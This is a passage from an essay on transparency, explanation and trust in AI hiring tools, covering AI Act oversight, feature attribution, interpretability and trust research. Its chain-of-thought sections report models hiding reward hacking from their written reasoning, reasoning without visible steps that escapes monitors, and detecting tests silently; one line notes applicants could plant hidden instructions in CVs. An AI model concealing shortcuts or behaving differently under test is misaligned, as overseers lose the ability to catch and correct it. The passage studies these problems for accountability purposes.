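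Disclosure can also help people manipulate a system. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a student who learns how a university's software detects cheating and works out how to evade it. The strength of this objection depends on what people would do with the information. The employer benefits if applicants learn that the screening tool rewards a safety certificate and earn one, but not if they learn that it rewards the word "proactive" and simply add it.

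Publishing the exact prompt is riskier than publishing the criteria, because an applicant could use the prompt to write hidden instructions into a CV. If only an assessor sees the prompt, the assessor also has to check that it matches the criteria given to applicants, because the applicants can't.

### Disclosure to oversight bodies only

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) concluded that, at least for the time being, full transparency for oversight bodies alone was the only feasible option. He considered four objections to making everything public. Publishing datasets would violate people's privacy, publishing algorithms would have perverse effects, companies could lose their competitive edge, and the public would gain little because sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque anyway.

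The first three objections support this conclusion fairly well, because a small group under a duty of confidentiality can see sensitive material without spreading it. The objection about opacity supports it less, since an official cannot read billions of weights either. But an oversight body has more time and expertise to run tests than most applicants do.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale called this approach "qualified transparency". Söderlund argues that it works only if the body is independent, understands both the technology and its social effects, and can impose penalties. She finds that the AI Act largely adopts the approach, but gives different bodies different levels of access:

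| Body | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act | Documentation and the data used to train and test high-risk systems | They can get source code only with a reasoned request, when other checks are not enough |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documentation of high-risk systems listed in Annex III | They ask through the market surveillance authority, and can request further tests if the documents do not settle the matter |
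| Notified bodies, which certify products | Largely the same documentation as the regulators, and further tests | They cannot get source code |
| The EU's AI Office | Documentation of general-purpose models and any other information it needs to assess compliance | It supervises whole systems mainly where one company makes both the model and the system |

Everyone who receives information in this way has a duty of confidentiality, which explicitly covers source code.

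The maker of a recruitment tool can assess its own compliance without a notified body, so an outsider might not examine the tool until something has gone wrong. Any investigation could then involve two authorities, because a national regulator oversees the tool while the AI Office has powers over the company that supplies the model. Until the postponed rules apply in December 2027, the regulator may ask for technical documentation that the Act does not yet require anyone to write.

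### Whether sealed records and a competent authority are enough

If an authority can see everything, accountability may seem to need only confidential records and competent people to inspect them. Airline passengers, for example, do not read maintenance logs. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) also resists the general call for transparency, but it relies more on technical tools for verifying decisions than on trust in an authority.

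This objection is compatible with the dependences described above. The authority still needs traceable records and the ability to read them, so the system has to be transparent to the authority. The disagreement is over what the affected person needs. The applicant can probably do without the source code, the prompt and the other candidates' files, but she needs enough information to start a case. The authority decides for itself whether to use these powers, as Söderlund notes, and it may need a complaint to prompt it.

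The authority may also be less competent than the objection assumes. Söderlund cites underfunded data protection authorities as a worrying precedent, and warns that some governments may scale back enforcement to make it easier to deploy AI. National authorities have also been slow to start, which helped to delay the high-risk rules.

Even a capable authority can reach a decision that nobody outside can assess. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined whether Google had manipulated its search results to favour its own services. It closed the investigation without suing, despite a recommendation within the agency to sue. In a short public statement, it said that changes that had demoted some websites could plausibly have improved the search results. Pasquale suspected that politically appointed commissioners had overruled the recommendation. The European Commission investigated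 similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

Competition law differs between the US and the EU, so the European fine does not prove that the FTC was wrong. But the public had too little information to judge the FTC's decision. An authority can keep trade secrets confidential and still publish which version of a system it examined, which tests it ran and why it reached its conclusion.

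The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* raises a democratic objection to leaving oversight to experts. It argues that technical methods of transparency are essential but cannot replace transparency law, because they do not extend the participatory values behind the US Freedom of Information Act. The objection matters most when people disagree about the rule a system applies. An inspector might confirm that the screening tool penalises career breaks as the employer intended. Whether employers should be allowed to do that is a political question, and the public cannot debate it if the inspector's findings stay sealed.

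## What explanations and readings of a model's internals can show

An inspector might find that the screening tool penalises career breaks in general. This would not establish whether a career break was the reason this applicant did not get an interview. Even the model's developer, who has all the weights, may not know for certain. The developer can vary the input and see how the score changes, read any reasoning that the model wrote, or examine the numbers inside the network while it runs. Each approach can produce a convincing account that is wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output.

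### Explanations computed from outside the model

A feature attribution assigns each detail of the input a share of the result. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. LIME, the method in Creel's flu example, fits its simple formula to the model's responses to many altered copies of the input. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have led to a different result. None of these methods needs the weights, so the tool's maker could use them on a model it reaches only through an API.

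Two methods can disagree about the same score. Suppose that, averaged over many runs, the tool behaves as if it followed this rule:

- Start at 80.
- Subtract 8 if the applicant has little experience.
- Subtract 4 if she has no safety certificate.
- Subtract 7 if she has both a career break and little experience.

The applicant has all three drawbacks, so she scores 80 − 8 − 4 − 7 = 61. The lowest score among applicants invited to interview is again 66.

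To calculate the Shapley values, one starts with an imaginary application that has none of the drawbacks, adds them one at a time and notes how far each lowers the score. One repeats this for all six possible orders and averages the results for each drawback. The career break lowers the score by 7 points when added after little experience and by nothing when added before it, so its average is 3.5. Little experience lowers the score by 15 points when added after the break and by 8 when added before it, so its average is 11.5. The missing certificate always lowers the score by 4. The three values add up to 19, the whole difference between 80 and 61.

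For the counterfactuals, one takes the real application and corrects a single drawback:

| Drawback | Shapley value | Score if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience | −11.5 | 76 |
| No safety certificate | −4 | 65 |
| Career break | −3.5 | 68 |

According to the Shapley values, the missing certificate lowered her score more than the career break did. But she would have got the interview without the break, while with the certificate she would still have missed it by a point. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the Shapley value for the break is an average that includes imaginary applicants with plenty of experience, who lose no points for a break.

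The choice of comparison can also change the result of a single method. If the imaginary application already had little experience, the Shapley value of the break would be the full 7 points, more than the certificate's 4. An employer could therefore make the career break look more or less important without saying anything false.

LIME's results also vary by chance, because it alters the copies at random. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) cites research in which the same prediction got qualitatively different explanations on different runs. Pathak calls this flaw structural, though using more copies should reduce it. Pathak proposes a quality score for explanations, with 30% of the weight given to agreement between SHAP and LIME. In a case study of a fraud detection system that was 98.46% accurate, the explanations for 23% of decisions fell below the required quality. But agreement is a weak test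 of faithfulness, because two methods can share a mistake.

A better test of an explanation is to use it to predict how an edit to the application will change the score, then make the edit and check. A counterfactual has already passed this test if someone has run the edited version. It is hard to change only one thing, though. Removing a career break from a CV means leaving the dates unexplained or inventing a job, and the invented job may itself affect the score.

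Even a perfect prediction describes only how inputs relate to outputs. Two models could follow the rule above exactly and compute the score in quite different ways.

### The model's written reasoning

The steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers are called its chain of thought. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the network also does a lot of computation for each token, most of which never appears in the text. The chain of thought may leave out something that affected the answer or include something that did not.

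Anthropic tested this in a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The maker of the screening tool could run a similar test by adding career breaks to applications and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the break when the score fell.

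Those models are now old, but researchers had already warned that the problem could get worse. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that reading a model's reasoning was a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, although it would miss some cases. They also thought this method might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how training decisions would affect it.

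Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has an example of such a decision. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any model it sells, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) drew attention to the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

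Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was one small run, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But a toolmaker could easily make the same mistake. If it noticed remarks about career breaks in the tool's reasoning and trained the model not to make them, the remarks might disappear while the lower scores remained.

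Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, measures this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

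The trend seems likely to continue, because it comes partly from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, the main aim of the first stage of training. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Later training can also make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how much the reasoning reveals, but expects the reasoning to reveal less as models become more intelligent.

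A recruiter can read a CV in a few minutes. A model's performance in mathematics is a loose guide to its performance on other work, but a current model may well be able to judge an application without writing out any steps. The reasons it then writes could be sensible yet have had no effect on the score.

### Finding features and testing them

If much of the reasoning happens inside the network, a developer with the weights can examine it by recording activations, the numbers that the network's units (neurons) produce as the model processes an application. Researchers then look for features, patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a career break.

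The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common. For years this seemed not to work, because many neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts stores unrelated ones together. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as combinations of a few features from a much longer list.

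A feature that is active whenever an application contains a career break shows that the model detects the break, but not that the break affects the score. To test that, a researcher can set the feature to zero while the model runs and change nothing else. If the score of an applicant with a break rises from 61 to 68 and the scores of people without one stay the same, the model probably uses the feature to penalize the break. If the applicant's score stays at 61, the break may not have affected it, or another part of the network may carry the same information.

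Experiments like this need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a random network. If the new explanation looks just as good, the original is not evidence of anything the real model learned.

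### Whether individual neurons make sense

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

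Some neurons that seem to detect unrelated things may have come to do so through a series of sensible steps. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and a judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. The judge was 95% accurate, but the test was fairly easy because activating passages were compared with random text.

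A harder test was to switch off a neuron, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then replace its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could fix. A short description therefore captures most, but not all, of what a neuron does when it is strongly active.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron that responds to questions about both a password-cracking program and the Bible. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

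They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate state into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy measurements were distorting the lens's results, and published an improved version.

Even if almost every neuron makes sense, an explanation of a whole output may still be too large to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost as good as before. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These results are compatible with Cammarata's 90% estimate, which the group has not yet tested. A developer might understand each neuron that helped to produce the score of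 61 and still need to summarise hundreds of thousands of them, and that summary could be unfaithful too.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that adjusting them changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. A developer could try the same approach on a penalty for career breaks.

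### Anthropic's change of priorities

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes a change of direction at Anthropic, which has one of the best-known interpretability teams. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full understanding has proved difficult to reach, and partial answers are needed more urgently than before. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and investigators of recent incidents have needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

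Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Complete explanation is no longer the main goal of these two leading teams, although Cammarata's results may be a reason to return to it.

Anthropic has made more progress translating activations directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention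 this.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. A description could contain a false detail that the second copy does not use, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Relying on someone else's reading

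The applicant cannot do any of this work herself. She may get an explanation because the law entitles her to one, but it will come from the employer or its suppliers, who have an interest in its content.

A counterfactual is the easiest kind of explanation to check. If the employer says an applicant would have scored 68 without the break, an appeals assessor with access to the same version of the tool can rerun the original and edited applications, provided the employer supplies the exact edited text. If the employer offers a feature attribution instead, the assessor should ask which imaginary candidate the applicant was compared with and whether a different one would change the ranking of features.

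Written reasoning is more useful as evidence against the tool than in its favour. If the model wrote that a two-year gap "raises concerns about commitment", the applicant has good reason to demand a test, even though the remark may not have affected her score. If the reasoning never mentions the gap, the employer cannot use that omission to show that the gap did not affect her score.

If the provider of a closed model says it looked for a penalty on career breaks and found none, an outside assessor should give that little weight, because the method may have missed the penalty. A reported penalty deserves more confidence if the provider also switched off the relevant feature and published how much the scores changed, along with the results of the same test on unrelated features. The assessor could then remove the career break from real applications and check whether the scores change by a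 similar amount. This requires access to the tool but not to the model's weights.

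## When trust without inspection is justified

An appeals assessor may be able to rerun the screening tool, but most people who depend on an AI system cannot test it. They are in much the same position as a patient who takes a pill without knowing how it works, a passenger who boards a plane without meeting the pilot, or a saver who never sees the bank's books.

It is reasonable to trust a medicine, a pilot or a bank without inspection mainly because somebody else has checked, and because failures have consequences. Regulators have reviewed trials of the medicine. The pilot has passed examinations and will be on board if anything goes wrong. In many countries, a public scheme repays savers up to a limit if their bank fails. An AI system can have similar checks and protections, but an applicant rejected by a screening tool cannot assume that the tool has them.

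### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the philosophical literature and describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as confidence in the other person's goodwill or commitment. People who rely on a car are disappointed when it does not start, but they feel betrayed when a friend they trust reveals a secret.

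Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of a person or thing, so either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification, and her patients very probably trusted her.

Onora O'Neill argues for well-placed trust and rejects the common aim of increasing trust. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) defines well-placed trust as trust in matters where the other party is reliable, competent and honest. Her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* points out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, she adds that people need trust only because guarantees are incomplete. By her standard, getting applicants to trust screening tools more would be an improvement only if the tools deserved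 that trust.

*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that narrow AI systems cannot respond to being trusted, so people should instead trust those who can respond and be held responsible. On this view, a job applicant can rely on an employer's AI tool, but only the employer and the tool's maker can earn or betray her trust. The aim for the tool itself is calibrated trust, which despite its name is a kind of reliance that should match how reliable the system actually is.

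### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, set out when people may believe the results of a computation they cannot inspect. They were writing about scientific simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of justified belief:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
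2. A simulation can be a reliable process even if nobody can check all its steps.
3. Researchers are therefore justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation without checking the steps.

The hard part is establishing that a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
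- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers compare models built in different ways. Two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one put the share of people affected 5–10% higher. A shared result is less likely to be an accident of one design.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before lend support to new programs that use them properly.
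- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require someone to show that a process is reliable. They also want reasons to think that the sources of evidence are reliable, but they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

The theory fits a screening tool less well than a simulation. There is little to verify an applicant's score against, because no equation defines the correct one. Validation is incomplete, because the employer can see how well the people it hired perform but never learns how the rejected ones would have done, so a tool that turned away many good candidates could still have an excellent record. It is easier to show that the tool is reliable at tasks with checkable answers, such as extracting the full text of each application.

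In *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism as an externalist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy is not enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Durán reads its score of 0.954 as being right about 95% of the time, although the score is actually the chance that the network ranks a random pair of photographs, one from each group, in the right order. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, so nobody would be justified in inferring from a person's face that they are a criminal. Similarly, a tool might predict past recruiters' choices almost perfectly without identifying who can do the job.

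Durán therefore also considers whether the system fits established knowledge of its subject and whether it has survived debate and testing by the relevant communities. These additions make the theory more plausible but harder to apply. Durán does not say how much weight each kind of evidence should get, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same tool is reliable.

A recruiter also reviews the tool's scores. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that an affected person, here the applicant, is justified in accepting a joint decision if the human and the AI system form a reliable process together. One sign of this is that the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone. However, they cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which pairs often outperformed people working alone but, on average,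 did not outperform the better partner. An employer therefore cannot assume that a recruiter's review makes the scores more reliable. Ferrario and colleagues would also ask how the pair performs for different groups of people, who monitors it, and how users learn of updates.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019, the ethicist Alex London argued that medicine has always depended on things nobody fully understands. His argument has four steps:

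1. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials showed that the theory was false.
2. Careful testing can show that a treatment works before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
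3. Researchers can test the accuracy of an opaque diagnostic system in a similar way.
4. Where causal knowledge is poor, doctors should therefore prefer a system that has proved more accurate to a less accurate one that they can explain.

London sets strict conditions for trusting a system without inspection. He says regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, researchers should compare it with existing care in trials before doctors use it, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. His argument does not support using a general-purpose model for whatever task is at hand.

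One of London's examples also shows a weakness in relying on tests. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld it from the asthmatic patients it was saving. London replies that the prediction was accurate and that the mistake would be using it for an untested purpose. But a test on the old records would not have revealed the danger, so somebody had to notice the pattern or run a trial of the new use.

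*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The argument is harder to apply to hiring. A drug trial measures what happens to patients with and without the treatment, while an employer usually has no results for the people it rejected. It could get some by interviewing a random sample of applicants below the cut-off and counting how many deserved an offer. Another difference is that patients take aspirin for their own benefit and can stop, whereas a hiring tool saves the employer time and its mistakes harm applicants.

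### What accuracy leaves out

An applicant may have a fair complaint even when a tool is very accurate. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that evidence of reliability concerns a system's overall record, not the individual decision. Knowing that the tool is right about 95% of applicants does not help someone in the other 5% show that it was wrong about her. The paper adds that ordinary people cannot be expected to assess reliability themselves, and that when a public institution uses opaque models, this may raise doubts about whether it exercises its power legitimately.

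A perfect record also does not reveal the grounds for a decision. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly reliable model may not share the structure of what it predicts. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis may not care about the grounds for it, but a job applicant has more reason to, because employment law restricts the grounds on which an employer may reject her.

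A reliabilist can reply that the theory concerns only whether the employer may believe the score. This is a good defence of the theory, but it means an employer could be justified in believing a score and still be wrong not to give the applicant the reasons for it.

### The double-standard argument

Recruiters do not fully understand their own decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their reasoning before criticising it:

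1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. The demand is therefore mistaken.

For the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that people often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. One review found that prejudicial publicity affects even judges much as it affects jurors, yet nobody asks judges to describe what happened in their brains.

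Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but object to demanding an account of a system's inner workings. They would accept the kinds of reasons people give one another, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, and concede that a higher standard might be justified for machines that could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

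Hill rejects the second premise because a person and an AI system can be equally opaque without being equally risky. Human thinking is opaque in ways that are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems vary widely and change fast. A recruiter's prejudices are probably of a familiar kind, but a hiring tool might penalise something nobody would think to check.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard on other grounds. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Only the software's design shows why a single faulty sensor was enough to cause a disaster. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing does not explain this. Engineers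 can examine and change such a design, which makes them more responsible for it than anyone is for the design of a human brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines should be held to a higher standard than humans by default.

Their example supports documentation and testing better than it supports reading a model's weights, because a penalty for career breaks would be much harder to find in the weights than a dependence on one sensor.

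Another objection is that a tribunal can question a recruiter, and an employer can dismiss one. Zerilli and colleagues answer that sanctions exist to counter bad motives, which machines do not have. This overlooks the companies that build, sell and configure the machines. Those companies may save money by skipping tests. Sanctions on them can still work, but they require records of what each company did.

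Being able to question a recruiter is a less clear advantage, since a recruiter may invent reasons just as a model may. The tool is easier to examine in one respect, because its maker can run the 500 pairs of applications through it. A recruiter given the same thousand applications would soon notice the pattern, which makes such tests almost impossible to run on a person. Since they are easy to run on the tool, there is good reason to require them.

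### How much a clean test record supports

Suppose the tool's maker submits *n* applications and the tool extracts the full text every time. If *p* is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

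*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the tool's failure rate is about 0.1%. If the tool failed more often than once in a thousand applications, it would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. An employer that receives 200,000 applications a year could still lose text from 200 of them. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

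The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that real cases are of the same kind as the test cases, and that the system has not changed.

Trials are not independent if they share a cause of failure. The maker might create its 3,000 files by producing 100 versions of each of 30 CVs. If the tool cannot read a two-column layout, it may fail on all 100 versions of every CV that has one and on none of the rest. In the worst case, the maker has only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 10%.

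Real cases can differ from test cases from the start or drift away from them later. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives medical examples of drift: a hospital replaces its records software, wealthier people move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts more patients to seek help for the same condition. In hiring, applicants might start using a new CV template. A good overall result can also hide thin evidence about a particular group. If only 60 of the 3,000 test files came from people with career breaks, the limit for them is 5%.

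Hatherley makes a similar point against the advice to defer to whichever is more reliable, the expert or the machine. Which one is more reliable may depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, the local community or patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison.

The system changes whenever its maker or a supplier updates it, sometimes without the maker's knowledge. Developers often retrain a model to handle new kinds of cases that the earlier tests didn't cover, but retraining can invalidate those tests. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes reduced a model's accuracy, overall or for the group it served worst. Strictly, each version needs its own clean trials, so a maker that updated its tool every week would need 3,000 new ones a week to keep supporting the 0.1% figure.

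A system may also recognise tests and treat them differently from real cases, even when the two look alike to the tester. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only then. Some language models can detect that they are being tested without mentioning it in their output. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, but test results alone cannot establish that. More trials would only measure the model's behaviour under test more precisely. The maker would learn more by randomly sampling real applications after the tool had scored them and comparing the extracted text with the original files.

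## How disclosure and explanation affect people's trust

A recruiter may trust a screening tool too much or too little, even when there is good evidence about how reliable it is. Many experiments have tested whether explaining an AI system, or disclosing its use, affects people's trust in it. Some measure how much people trust the system, usually by asking them to rate their trust. Others measure whether people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

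An explanation can lead people to make more good decisions overall while catching fewer of an AI tool's mistakes. Suppose a hiring tool assesses ten candidates and gets eight right. A recruiter agrees with six of the eight correct assessments and one of the two mistaken ones, so she makes seven good decisions. If a fluent explanation then persuades her to agree with all ten assessments, she makes eight good decisions but catches neither mistake.

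### Whether explanation raises trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied an online course whose students graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see their final grade alone, the grade with a short explanation of the adjustment, or the grade with the explanation and all the individual grades behind it. The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

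| What students saw | Trust if the grade was more than two points below their own estimate | Trust otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The short explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but the gap reopened when students were also given the extra data. Kizilcec suggests that the data confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The study was small and did not directly test whether the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 could be due to chance. The gap also closed partly because the other students' trust was lower. The experiment did not examine whether the grades deserved trust, so the same explanation might have been just as reassuring if the software had adjusted the grades badly.

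Orgill (2026) tested explanations of software that grades mathematical proofs. The explanations made students consider the software more accurate, but didn't make them more willing to let it grade them in a test. This may be because the students already trusted such software more than students in earlier studies had.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies by Atf and Lewis (2025), found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies predate generative AI or concern other kinds of system, and two-thirds measured trust with questionnaires. The correlation reflects only how much people trusted the systems, so explanations that led people to trust bad systems could have produced the same result.

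### Disclosing that AI was used

An employer that tells applicants about its screening tool may lose some of their trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a summary from their university, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors had 18% less trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed it.

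Neither softer wording, such as saying that a person had checked the AI's output, nor mandatory disclosure prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They analysed written interviews, then ran an experiment with invented scenarios and a replication. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less normal, so the person seemed less committed and less authentic, and others trusted them less. Schilke and Reimann did all of this work themselves, but *AI and the research assistant* (2026) cites a separate team, Reif, Larrick and Soll, who also found that observers penalise workers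 for using AI.

These experiments measure trust in the person or company using AI, but they do not show whether people are wrong to lose that trust. A professor, for example, might grade better or worse with AI. An employer therefore cannot use the results to argue that applicants would judge its tool more accurately if they did not know about it.

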